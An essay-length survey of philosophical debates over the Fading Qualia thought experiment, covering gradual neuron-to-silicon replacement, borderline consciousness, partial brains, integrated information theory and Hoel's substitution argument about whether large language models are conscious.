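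In one thought experiment, surgeons suppress the brain region that normally produces the experience of thirst and let a chip do its work. When the patient introspects carefully, the chip sends the same signal that the region would have sent, and the patient says that they still feel thirsty. This report should not reassure anyone who already worried that silicon might not produce experience.

Schneider expects the losses to come in steps small enough for the patient to assess. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that people sometimes make mistakes more easily when they slide into them slowly. The patient might notice if experience disappeared early in the surgery, when most of the brain was still biological, but Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume it would disappear that early. Even an early loss might be of a kind that introspection tends to miss.

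Schneider considered a "sham qualia chip", which makes people believe that they still have an experience they have lost. She argued that such a chip would take a lot of extra engineering and a deliberate effort to deceive people, so the public would probably know about it. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer that engineers could make one without meaning to deceive anyone, because if they copy everything a piece of brain tissue does, they will also copy the signals that introspection relies on.

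They still think the test could be useful to people whose theories emphasise how the brain's parts are connected. A silicon brain installed in one operation might behave normally but pass signals mainly in one direction, without the feedback loops found in human brains. Replacing the brain gradually might reveal this difference, which would matter to supporters of integrated information theory. But the test would then check the brain's organisation, and only people who already accepted such a theory could draw conclusions about experience. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, predicts that machines will claim to be conscious before we know whether to believe them.

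### Whether we could be in Joe's position

Chalmers's defenders can ask the critics how they know they are not in Joe's position themselves. If a lucid, attentive person can be wrong about almost all of their experience because of what their brain is made of, perhaps neurons are the wrong material. Another reader of the 2022 post suggested that we might already be like the fully replaced patient and only think we are like the original person.

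Vacchablogga considers several answers and finds them all inadequate. We cannot check our judgements against our experience without relying on those same judgements. Evolution would not have favoured beings with accurate introspection over functionally identical beings without it, because both would survive and reproduce equally well. Simplicity may give us a reason to reject the idea that an evil demon is deceiving us about the external world, since that idea adds a demon to our picture of reality, but the idea that our brains are made of the wrong material adds nothing comparable. We might be reassured if most materials supported experience, but it is hard to see how we could find that out if functional organisation does not determine experience.

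This is the best answer Chalmers's defenders have, and it resembles Shoemaker's question about how we know that our own pains are real. But the answer gives no reason to prefer the general principle to the human-tissue principle. If either is true, healthy people with ordinary brains are not in Joe's position. We have no independent evidence for either, so if avoiding scepticism justifies assuming the general principle, it equally justifies assuming the human-tissue principle.

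Organisational invariance alone would not show that reports from a partly replaced brain can be trusted. It implies that a person and a silicon duplicate with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, but both could still describe those experiences wrongly, for example by calling faint ones vivid.

Defenders of the general principle can still argue that the human-tissue principle makes the reliability of our judgements suspiciously lucky. A silicon isomorph would make the same judgements as we do, but ours would be reliable because we happen to be made of the right material. If the general principle is true, their reliability does not depend on this luck.

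Schwitzgebel rejects the Fading Qualia argument but finds a similar thought persuasive. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he asks us to imagine a universe with at least a thousand species whose behaviour is as sophisticated as ours. If only humans were conscious, we would be special, much as we would be if we lived at the exact centre of the universe. He and Jeremy Pober argue that we should not assume we are special in this way without evidence.

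This argument does not rely on reports from partly replaced brains. But it supports a less precise conclusion, that sophisticated beings made of other materials are probably conscious, not that a silicon copy of you would have the same experiences as you. Our own consciousness may also affect which cases we can consider to a greater extent than the argument assumes. If only lottery winners found out about the lottery, they could not work out from their own success how many tickets had won. Similarly, if only conscious beings can wonder whether they are lucky to be conscious, we may learn little from our own consciousness about how common consciousness is.

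Vacchablogga suggests that the threat of scepticism may still give us a practical reason to accept the general principle when developing a theory of consciousness. Such a theory has to rely on what we know about our own experience, so it has little hope of succeeding if we know nothing about that experience. But this would not justify relying on the principle when deciding whether to replace your brain with silicon. Similarly, researchers developing a drug might have to make an untested assumption that implies the drug is safe, but that would not be a good reason to take the drug before anyone had tested it.

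## Whether consciousness could become indeterminate rather than faint

Schwitzgebel and Block answer Chalmers by accepting that Joe, whose brain is half silicon, could be badly wrong about what he sees. Mogensen tries to answer Chalmers without doubting anyone's introspection. He suggests that nobody in the middle of the series has a dim experience to misreport. Instead, it is indeterminate (there is no definite answer) whether the person there still has the original vivid experience of the basketball game. But it is determinate that they have no other experience, such as one of pale pink uniforms.

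### Heaps and borderline cases

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Someone with no hair is bald and someone with a full head of hair is not, but for some people in between there seems to be no right answer, however carefully we count their hairs. The heap paradox, which seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, depends on this kind of vagueness.

Chalmers denies that Fading Qualia is a heap argument, because it allows for a continuum, and Mogensen accepts this defence. But Chalmers's continuum is one of vividness, running from bright red through pale pink to nothing. Mogensen instead proposes a continuum in how true it is to say that the person has the vivid experience.

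On some theories of vagueness, the statement that a borderline person is bald is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. One such theory, supervaluationism, starts from the different ways we could make "bald" precise. We could choose any of several cut-offs for the number of hairs without misusing the word, though not one that made a person with a full head of hair bald. A statement is true if it is true on every permissible cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. Some versions add degrees of truth, so that a statement is truer the more cut-offs it is true on.

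### Ten steps from neurons to silicon

Mogensen applies this to a biological theory on which the experience of the game *is* a certain pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. The surgeons preserve the pattern but change what it is made of, so it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is still brain activity. The meaning of "brain" does not specify how much of the active material has to be neural.

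Suppose the surgeons replace the neurons with silicon in ten equal steps, and there are five permissible cut-offs for counting as a brain: at most 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent silicon.

| Silicon | Cut-offs on which the system has the vivid experience | "It has the vivid experience" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30% | 5 of 5 | True |
| 40% | 4 of 5 | Indeterminate |
| 50% | 3 of 5 | Indeterminate |
| 60% | 2 of 5 | Indeterminate |
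| 70% | 1 of 5 | Indeterminate |
| 80–100% | 0 of 5 | False |

The claim that the experience is present at 50 per cent silicon and gone at 60 is true for only one choice of cut-off, so it is not simply true. The same applies to every other step, and in that sense the experience never suddenly disappears. It does not turn pink either, because on each cut-off a system has either the full experience or none.

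At 50 per cent, Joe says he is having a vivid experience of red. He is right on three of the cut-offs and has no experience on the other two, so the claim that he is conscious *and* mistaken about his experience is false on all five.

Joe would still insist that he was definitely conscious. Mogensen points out that Robot would too, and that Chalmers's argument relies on how well *conscious* beings judge their experiences. We have no agreed examples of beings whose consciousness is indeterminate, so we have no evidence that they would judge their own condition correctly.

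Mogensen acknowledges that the theory has an odd consequence. Every cut-off places the end of the experience at some step, so it is true that the experience ends at some step, but it is not true of any particular step that the experience ends there. My invented table also has sharp boundaries, since the verdict changes from "true" to "indeterminate" between 30 and 40 per cent. A fuller account would have to make those boundaries vague as well.

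### Why the experience has to be a single pattern

The surgeons could begin by replacing all the neurons that encode visual information and leaving the rest alone, rather than replacing neurons at random. If experience requires neurons, we might expect Joe to go on hearing the crowd but definitely see nothing, like Searle's patient early in the surgery. Joe would then be conscious, rational and unaware that he was blind, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds implausible.

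Mogensen therefore needs a second assumption, which he calls neural holism. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that conscious experience in people involves synchronised activity that joins distant groups of neurons into one brain-wide pattern. (Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of this could not be conscious.) Mogensen assumes that the parts of such a pattern produce experiences only as parts of the whole, so the neurons that encode the noise of the crowd would not produce an experience of noise by themselves.

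On this assumption, Joe cannot lose only his sight when chips take over his visual processing. He has the entire original experience if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it if the pattern does not. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any of the experience. Mogensen says blindness from brain damage is different because the brain-wide pattern then lacks visual information. In Joe's brain, the chips still supply that information.

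This assumption is hard to accept, because it implies that replacing neurons that deal only with vision could make it indeterminate whether Joe still has a headache. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Mogensen called the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

Mogensen supports it with a more general view, phenomenal holism, which holds that a person's total experience at a moment comes first and its parts are conscious only because they belong to it. This would explain why we experience the sight of the players and the noise of the crowd together. Chalmers himself has accepted phenomenal holism, with some caveats. If experiences are patterns of brain activity, as the biological theory holds, phenomenal holism leads to neural holism. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers cannot use Fading Qualia against the biological theory.

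Some neuroscientists reject holism's brain-wide picture. Victor Lamme argues that activity within visual areas at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. If he is right, replacing those areas might remove visual experience while leaving hearing intact, and Mogensen's reply fails. But this local activity need not be available for report, so even healthy people might have experiences that introspection misses. Mogensen thinks this undermines Chalmers's confidence in introspection, so that Chalmers's argument faces a problem whether holism or Lamme's theory is right. He allows that Chalmers might avoid the problem by rejecting holism without adopting a theory like Lamme's.

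I think the trouble is less serious if Lamme is right. A person fails to report an experience that never reaches introspection. Joe, however, is attending to the uniforms and confidently misdescribes his experience of them, and a local theory does not by itself make that error likely.

### If there is a sharp boundary that nobody can find

Another theory of vagueness, epistemicism, denies that there are truth-value gaps. It holds that "bald" has an exact boundary, perhaps at some particular number of hairs, but that we cannot find out where it is. If "brain" also has an exact boundary, replacing one particular neuron takes the system across it. On the biological theory, vivid experience then vanishes all at once, which Chalmers considers absurd.

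Mogensen tries to make this seem less absurd with an analogy. Imagine writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The writing gets fainter, but every sentence describes the socks as equally bright. Similarly, whatever carries Joe's experience might degrade while the experience goes on representing a bright yellow jersey, until there is no experience left.

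Joe would then be right about how bright the jersey looks. He would also be unlikely to notice that anything had degraded, because we learn about our experiences mainly by attending to what they represent. If you try to concentrate on your experience of a blue sky, you tend to concentrate on the blue of the sky instead. This observation goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1903.

The example shows how a gradual change could end in a sudden loss, but it does less to explain why silicon should cause one. Writing becomes harder to read as it fades, whereas Joe's chips do everything his neurons did. His brain has degraded only in the sense that less of it is neural, and only someone who already believes that experience requires neurons would regard that as degradation.

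### Less experience of the same quality

Bostrom (2006) proposes in *Quantity of experience* that Joe has less experience of the same quality. He reaches this proposal by considering computers, assuming that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If two separate computers run the program, he argues, there are two experiences, even if they are exactly alike. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world.

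Bostrom then imagines a computer with unreliable parts, such as logic gates that each give the correct output with a probability of 99 per cent. By luck, every part gives the correct output throughout one run. The computer has really run the program if its parts are almost perfectly reliable, but has only imitated a run if their outputs are pure chance. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability between these extremes. There is also no reason for one part of the experience to vanish before another, since all the components are equally unreliable. He concludes that the *quantity* of experience falls smoothly as the parts become less reliable, so that a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind. The missing 0.15 is the same kind of difference as that between two people in pain and one.

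Bostrom compares this with the silicon brain. Red would not become pink, as it might for Joe, and no new feelings of bewilderment would arise, as they do for Searle's patient. Bostrom also mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer runs the program, but suggests that fractional numbers of minds could describe such cases more precisely.

Mogensen distinguishes Bostrom's proposal from his own by noting that "Someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when one is. So a smaller amount of experience is different from its being less true that there is experience. Mogensen also objects that the experience would still vanish suddenly at the end. Bostrom could reply that losing the last hundredth of a mind is a small loss, however vivid the experience.

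A bigger difficulty is that Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. The quantity of experience falls in Bostrom's computer because its outputs depend less and less on its inputs, which doesn't happen in Joe's brain. If computers can be conscious, as Bostrom assumes, Joe should have as much experience as anyone. Someone who thinks silicon cannot support experience may still use the idea that experience varies in quantity, but needs another reason to expect Joe's to fall. Bostrom claims only to have weakened one argument for organisational invariance, and says the principle may be plausible on other grounds.

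### Searle's on/off switch

Searle seems unable to use Mogensen's main reply, because Searle's view does not allow it to be indeterminate whether Joe is conscious. Dennett's review quotes Searle as saying that "Consciousness is an on/off switch; a system is either conscious or not". Searle admitted that he had no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs or snails are conscious, but on his view there is a definite answer in each case. Dennett complained that this ruled out a spider being "sort of" conscious.

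Searle's *Consciousness* contrasts two hypotheses about how experiences fit together. On the building-block view, the brain assembles a conscious field from separate experiences, such as seeing red and tasting coffee. If that is right, triggering the right activity in an unconscious patient might produce an experience of red and nothing else. Searle doubts this is possible. He is much more sympathetic to holism, the view that the brain produces a single conscious field, which seeing and hearing then modify. Someone who wakes in a dark, silent room already has such a field, and turning on the light changes its form. Searle says he used to think of visual experience as a part of the whole, and he leaves it to scientists to decide between the hypotheses.

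The newer view complicates his silicon story. In the 1992 version, the patient loses sight but still hears the doctors, as if the surgeons could remove one part of experience at a time. If experience is a single field, it is not obvious that replacing the visual cortex would remove only sight, especially when the chips keep sending the usual signals.

Searle could adopt the version with an exact but unknown boundary, on which the whole conscious field disappears at once, but he would need a different reason for the boundary. In Mogensen's version, the boundary depends on what counts as a brain. For Searle, what matters is whether a system has the power to cause consciousness, whatever we call the system, so he would have to explain why replacing one particular neuron removes that power.

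Searle's favourite comparison, which he makes in *The Problem of Consciousness*, is between consciousness and the liquidity of water. But there seems to be no exact number of molecules at which water becomes liquid, so if consciousness resembles liquidity in this respect, we should expect borderline cases. Searle says that such comparisons are imperfect, so he can reject this part of it, but he then needs another reason to believe that consciousness is either on or off.

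### Whether borderline consciousness makes sense

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, share Searle's intuition. An experience that is faint, or confused and half-awake, is still an experience. A borderline case would be stranger, because there would be no definite answer to whether being in that state was like anything at all.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that borderline cases of consciousness probably exist because the three alternatives are worse: nothing is conscious, everything is, or a sharp line separates conscious systems from unconscious ones. He sets aside the first two as extreme. A sharp line is unlikely because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information.

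Consciousness might still appear abruptly, as ice does when water freezes, but freezing changes many properties of water together. Schwitzgebel finds no such wide-ranging change at every boundary between conscious and unconscious states, or between species. If consciousness could switch on while almost nothing else changed, it would seem to have hardly any effects. This objection has less force against someone who thinks a silicon isomorph lacks experience, since they already accept that experience can vanish without changing how the brain functions.

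Alternatively, the line might separate no consciousness from a tiny amount, as owning one penny differs from owning nothing. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have so little. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it has visual experience at all, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot.

Schwitzgebel also answers the complaint that we cannot imagine a borderline case of consciousness. When we try, we ask what the case would be like, but if it were definitely like something, it would not be borderline. This is like looking for borderline baldness through a filter that shows only definitely bald people. The philosopher Michael Antony objects that we understand a vague word only if we can imagine a series of cases that passes through its borderline, as we can by varying the amount of hair on a head. Schwitzgebel replies that we may understand consciousness only partly. In 1500, for example,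 people could talk about gold and living things without knowing what made something gold or where the line between living and nonliving things fell.

This is a good answer to the charge that borderline consciousness is incoherent, but Joe is not a typical borderline case. Schwitzgebel expects to find such cases among, for example, simple animals, fetuses, and people falling asleep or waking up. Joe, by contrast, follows a basketball game and discusses it intelligently, perhaps for years, while there is no fact about whether he experiences any of it.

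Schwitzgebel also discusses a different kind of indeterminacy, proposed by the philosopher David Papineau. Suppose people who have a word for whale oil meet a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Their past use of the word may not determine whether it refers to the substance or to anything that does the same job. Papineau thinks our use of "conscious" may likewise not determine whether it refers to a property of neurons or to a functional property that always accompanies it in people. A silicon copy has only the functional property, so even Robot, with no neurons left, would be an indeterminate case. Schwitzgebel is doubtful, because he thinks "conscious" refers to one obvious property that all our experiences share.

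Mogensen argues that Chalmers cannot simply insist that consciousness has no borderline cases. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks that experience is a kind of brain activity has good reason to expect experience to have borderline cases too. But whether a half-silicon organ counts as a brain seems to be a question about how to use a word, like whether a bronze statue is still "a bronze" after its admirers have slowly replaced the bronze with gold. Whether Joe's head hurts doesn't seem to depend on how we use words, so Mogensen's reply gives little reason to expect borderline cases of pain to anyone who doesn't already identify pain with brain activity.

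## What stays the same when brain parts are replaced, removed or replayed

Mogensen's reply and Chalmers's argument both assume that each chip does exactly what its neuron did. Some philosophers doubt that anything except a living neuron could do this. Others have imagined operations that change the brain's functional organisation without changing what the person says. In those cases, even functionalists have reason to accept that experience could disappear without anyone noticing.

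### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Chalmers's chip takes in electrical and chemical signals, computes a response and sends signals out. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that neurons do more than pass on all-or-nothing electrical signals. For example, nitric oxide affects them, and this gas can spread between cells without crossing a synapse, the junction where one neuron normally signals to another. Astrocytes, brain cells that aren't neurons, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as startle responses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal. Some of the chemistry that keeps a neuron alive therefore also carries messages, so a chip that ignored this chemistry couldn't copy all of the neuron's messages.

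Chalmers allows for some of this. If the brain's other cells matter, he says, they count as parts of its functional organisation, and the surgeons will replace them too. The chips could also track nitric oxide by calculating how it would have spread, but they would have to do so quickly. Cao points out that simulating just two interacting proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, quotes Block, who likewise doubted that chips could simulate some of these processes "in real time in a small space", though he set the doubt aside for the sake of argument.

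However, a chip might not need to simulate every molecule. It has to match the neuron's effects on its surroundings, and a simpler calculation might do that well enough, just as engineers can predict how water will flow through a pipe without following each molecule.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith (2016) raises the more basic difficulty that "well enough" has no fixed meaning, because functional similarity comes in degrees. Chalmers chooses a level of detail fine enough to determine behaviour, but one can also describe behaviour more or less finely. In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith gives the examples of a brain process that takes a millisecond longer and an arm that rises a millimetre higher.

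He expects such differences to build up during the surgery. Neurons change as they work, so they may respond differently to the same stimulus the second time, whereas engineers design computer parts to change as little as possible. As chips replace more neurons, the way the patient's brain works will change more and more, and so will the patient's behaviour. Godfrey-Smith concludes that nothing compels us to believe the patient still has the kind of experience people have. Unlike Searle, he thinks computers really process information rather than merely simulate doing so, but in a different way from living brains.

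Chalmers replied to the talk by pointing out that brains are noisy. A neuron might respond to the same situation in slightly different ways, so a chip only has to stay within the range of responses the neuron could have given. Godfrey-Smith answers that this argument compares single responses, while the important differences accumulate over time.

But differences can accumulate without experience fading. If the noise in your brain had been slightly different this morning, you might have said and learned different things by now, but your experience would be no fainter. Godfrey-Smith's argument works only if chips differ from neurons in some consistent way that matters for experience.

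He suggests that experience may depend on large-scale rhythms of electrical activity, which an EEG can detect, as well as on signals between individual neurons. Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and their brain activity mostly matched the large object's flicker. When the researchers made the small object rewarding by stimulating a circuit in the flies' brains, the flies attended to it more, and one of the brain's own rhythms synchronised with its flicker. This links the rhythm to attention, but flies cannot report what they experience.

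Chalmers's reply to the suggestion about rhythms is that if they influence what neurons do, they are part of the brain's functional organisation, so chips that leave them out do not preserve it. If they have no such influence, surgeons could remove them without changing the brain's processing, and the argument about Joe would apply as before.

Other critics question the link between experience and life. *Minds, machines, and molecules* argues that some existing molecular machines have the fine-grained features of scale, setting and randomness that Godfrey-Smith considers important in living processes. *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* (Rosenberg, 2018) argues that Godfrey-Smith fails to explain experience in terms of metabolism, largely because of the way metabolism divides into modules.

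### If no exact copy is possible

According to Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious person has the same experiences. The principle does not depend on whether silicon can do what neurons do. If it cannot, no silicon system has that organisation, and Chalmers says that silicon systems are then irrelevant to the principle. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle.

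The surgery might also be impossible for a practical reason, such as a lack of room for the chips. Chalmers replies that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for those systems.

This protects the principle but may leave few cases for it to apply to. If only living brain tissue can do everything that living brain tissue does, the principle implies that brains like ours have experiences like ours, which Searle never denied. Real chips would only approximate the tissue they replaced, so Fading Qualia would not directly show that a person's experience would survive the replacement.

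Cao and Godfrey-Smith doubt that an operation of this kind could preserve the brain's organisation, so they don't give us a case in which experience disappears while that organisation stays the same.

### Removing what the brain never uses

A brain's functional organisation includes what its parts *would* do if they received different signals. Someone who calls a uniform red would have called it green if it had been green. Philosophers call facts like this counterfactuals. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that counterfactuals cannot affect experience, and that functionalism therefore fails.

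Bishop begins with a machine described by Alan Turing, in which a wheel clicks through three positions, one per second, unless a brake holds it still. If the brake stays off for six seconds, the wheel passes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A counter that runs from 1 to 6 could produce the same sequence if we label 1 and 4 as the first position, 2 and 5 as the second, and 3 and 6 as the third. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that we could label the changing states of a rock in a similar way. If going through the right sequence were enough for experience, rocks would have experiences.

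Chalmers objects that the counter copies only one run of the wheel. If someone applied the brake, the wheel would stop but the counter would carry on, so the two have different functional organisations.

Bishop answers with a variation on Fading Qualia. A conscious robot looks at a red square throughout the experiment and keeps reporting its colour. Engineers find a branch of its program that it never follows during this run, such as what to do if the square is green, and delete it. They repeat this until the robot can only go through one fixed sequence. At every stage, the robot goes through the same states as before. If its experience faded, it would have to be because it lost instructions it was never going to use, which Bishop finds implausible. He concludes that the final robot has the same experience as the first. But a rock could go through the same sequence, he argues, so functionalism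 implies that rocks are conscious.

Mallah (2009) retells the argument in *The partial brain thought experiment*, but has engineers replace the components with ones that go through a predetermined sequence of states, like a recording. This difference may matter because after Bishop's deletions each state of the robot still causes the next, but if every component follows its own recording, the components no longer affect one another and stay coordinated only because the recordings match.

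*On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* suggests that functionalists could base consciousness on the causal relations that actually occur in a system rather than on what it would do in other circumstances. They could then say that Bishop's robot stays conscious but a robot made of recordings does not. They would still have to explain why Bishop's final robot differs from a rock, perhaps by arguing that the rock's states match the program only because of how we label them.

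Chalmers replies to Bishop that the deletions would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs as well. The Fading Qualia argument is about someone whose beliefs survive, so it gives no reason to think this robot's experience would survive. He admits it may be hard to see how unused abilities could affect experience, but says it is hard to see how *any* physical property could.

Bishop also considers a robot whose camera is stuck on an image of a red square. It no longer responds to its surroundings, but its program is intact, so he sees no reason for its experience to change. Chalmers compares such a robot to a blind person. Unlike a preprogrammed robot's thoughts, a blind person's thoughts could still have gone differently.

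Mallah finds a gap in this reply. Suppose engineers replace only the visual system with recordings and leave the belief-forming parts of the brain unchanged. Those parts receive the same signals as before and could still respond to different ones, so the person still believes that they see red. If recordings cannot support experience, that belief is false, even though the person's thinking is intact.

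Chalmers could say that this person's visual system is faulty, because it would keep signalling red even if the uniforms turned green. Joe's visual system doesn't have this fault. That difference is real, but it doesn't change the signals that reach the belief-forming parts during the basketball game. If someone in this position can be rational and still badly wrong about what they see, Joe's good sense alone doesn't show that he couldn't be badly wrong too.

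Mallah adds that opponents of functionalism can borrow Chalmers's reply and say that replacing neurons with chips gradually destroys a person's beliefs while preserving their behaviour. Sepetyi's view that thinking requires experience would support this. Joe would then have fewer and fewer beliefs, so he might not be massively mistaken.

### A brain with parts missing

In Mallah's own thought experiment, surgeons remove parts of the brain without replacing them. The remaining tissue receives exactly the signals the missing parts would have sent, so it works as it would in a whole brain. The person keeps talking normally as the surgeons remove more and more of the brain.

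Mallah is a functionalist. He thinks experience could not stay the same as the brain disappeared, but he finds it implausible that it would vanish all at once. He concludes that it would become more and more partial, and illustrates this with mental arithmetic:

- **Whole brain:** 23 + 45 = 68, with nothing to carry.
- **Partial brain:** 2_ + 4_ = 6_, with nothing to carry.

The partial brain has lost the parts that add 3 and 5. It still receives the signal that there is nothing to carry, so it adds the tens correctly and believes the whole sum is finished. Its knowledge of the tens is intact, but it knows nothing about the units and cannot detect that anything is missing.

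In the same way, someone could lose some experiences completely while the others stayed vivid. Mallah allows that the remaining experience might become fuzzier too, but his argument does not depend on this. Mogensen had to assume that experience is holistic to rule out such piecemeal loss, whereas Mallah accepts that it could happen and takes this as evidence against a single "mind's eye" that sees everything in the mind.

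If a computer produces the replacement signals by simulating the missing tissue, a functionalist can say that the computer has taken over that tissue's role and that the person's experience survives. To rule out this reply, the signals have to come from something like a recording, or match the missing tissue's signals by luck. Mallah acknowledges that such signals would normally be very improbable.

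Suppose surgeons continue until only the neurons that control speech are left, and recorded signals drive them. The person still describes bright red uniforms. Functionalists, who believe that experience depends on the brain's functional organisation, must conclude that the experience disappeared at some point, because nearly all of that organisation has gone. Yet nothing the person said revealed the loss. Functionalists could avoid this conclusion by claiming that producing the right words is enough for experience, but then they would have to accept that a recording of the words "I am in pain" is in pain.

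Chalmers can accept such a disappearance, because a partial brain does not have the same functional organisation as a whole one. The doctors could also discover the loss by asking a question that had no recorded answer. But to reject the last stage of Searle's story, functionalists like Chalmers have to show that the brain's organisation has survived, not just the patient's normal speech.

Mallah uses the partial brain to answer Bishop. For a functionalist, a component that ignores its inputs contributes no more than a missing one, so experience should shrink as engineers install such components. He notes that someone who thinks only neurons support experience could likewise say that experience shrinks as silicon replaces neurons. Joe would then have some experiences at full strength and lack others, but he would still be wrong about those he lacked.

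### Two circuits that light the same lamp

Integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole, also predicts that experience can disappear without changing the system's outputs. If the connections run only one way, later parts have no effect on earlier ones, and the system has no integrated information. A small example shows how a system can lose its integrated information and still do the same things.

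Each circuit below has a button and a lamp. At each tick of a clock, every unit switches on or off according to the state of the button and the other units at the previous tick:

```
Feedback circuit              Feedforward circuit

A  =  button or B             C  =  button
B  =  A                       D  =  C
Lamp shows A                  E  =  button or D
                              Lamp shows E
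```

All the units start off. Someone presses the button at tick 1 and then leaves it alone:

| Tick | Button | A (lamp) | B | C | D | E (lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressed | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Not pressed | **On** | Off | On | Off | **On** |
| 3 | Not pressed | Off | On | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Not pressed | **On** | Off | Off | Off | **On** |
| 5 | Not pressed | Off | On | Off | Off | Off |

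The lamps match at every tick up to tick 5, and they would for any other pattern of button presses too. At tick 6 the feedback circuit's lamp would come on again and the feedforward circuit's lamp would stay off, so the feedforward circuit needs more units to match for longer.

In the feedback circuit, a pulse travels back and forth between A and B. While nobody is pressing the button, each unit's next state depends on the other, so the theory implies that the pair has some integrated information and a tiny amount of experience. In the feedforward circuit, the pulse passes from C to D to E and never returns, so the theory implies that this circuit has no experience.

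The circuits have different functional organisations, so Chalmers could accept this conclusion. But suppose a vast feedforward device replaced a person's whole brain and produced the same speech and movements for an afternoon. According to the theory, the person's experience would be gone, even though they would still say they admired the uniforms.

### Whether a hidden loss counts against a theory

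Some researchers think predictions like this make a theory untestable. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) describes the unfolding argument, which Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. The argument relies on a mathematical result that feedforward networks can approximate the input-output behaviour of networks with feedback as closely as one likes. Researchers learn about experiences mostly from what people say and do. If two systems say and do the same things, this evidence can't show that only one of them is conscious.

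Johannes Kleiner and Hoel extended this into the substitution argument in 2021. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from the system's reports or other behaviour. Suppose a theory predicts that a volunteer sees red, and the volunteer says "red". Researchers then replace the volunteer with a system that gives the same answers but works differently. They still infer that the system sees red, but the theory now predicts that it sees nothing. Hoel argues that if researchers can always make such a swap, the theory is already false.

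A theory can avoid this problem by basing its predictions only on inputs and outputs. But then the predictions can never differ from what researchers infer from behaviour, so no experiment could show the theory is wrong. Hoel calls such theories trivial.

He argues that functionalist theories face the same choice. Any task a computer can perform has a shortest program. If a theory implies that a longer program has experience but the shortest one doesn't, researchers can swap the programs and create a mismatch. If the theory implies the same about every program for the task, its predictions depend only on inputs and outputs.

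Defenders of integrated information theory could propose testing theories only on people and ignoring reports from substitutes. Hoel notes that this restriction suits the theory because the theory starts from the features of our own experience. He objects that the restriction is artificial and that nobody has explained how to distinguish a substitution from an ordinary experiment.

The defence is stronger than this suggests. A report is good evidence of experience only if we have reason to trust reports from that kind of system. Schwitzgebel argued that people who doubt silicon have no reason to trust Joe's. Hoel himself says that a lookup table is not conscious. If the table outputs "I see red" and a theory implies that it sees nothing, the mismatch seems to show that the report is unreliable, not that the theory is false.

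However, this defence makes it harder to support the theory's claims about unusual systems. If only reports from ordinary brains count as evidence, they give no reason to prefer integrated information theory to a rival that has the same implications for ordinary brains but implies that the feedforward device is conscious.

Hoel applies the substitution argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Once trained, a basic model responds to a given text with fixed probabilities. In principle, a very wide feedforward network could replace the model, and a lookup table could replace that network. Hoel argues that only a trivial theory could imply that the table is conscious, and that any theory on which the model is conscious but the table is not would face mismatches between its predictions and the table's words. He concludes that these models are not conscious, which assumes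 that some non-trivial, testable theory of consciousness exists. The earlier objection applies here too, because if the table's words are not evidence of experience, a mismatch with them does not show that the model lacks experience.

Hoel thinks the argument may not apply to people because they continually learn. A lookup table always gives the same answer to the same input, but a person may respond differently to a joke the second time they hear it. He proposes that experience requires continual learning, and perhaps that every experience must leave a trace. A silicon isomorph would also meet this requirement, since its chips would have to learn as neurons do.

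But Hoel's proposal also seems to allow consciousness to disappear unnoticed. He argues that learning must continue for as long as experience does. If a drug stopped all learning in a patient's brain for one second but left the existing connections working, then on his proposal the patient's experience would stop for that second, though the patient might calmly finish a sentence about the red uniforms. A gap in the patient's memory afterwards would not show whether experience had stopped, just as it did not for Penfield's walker.
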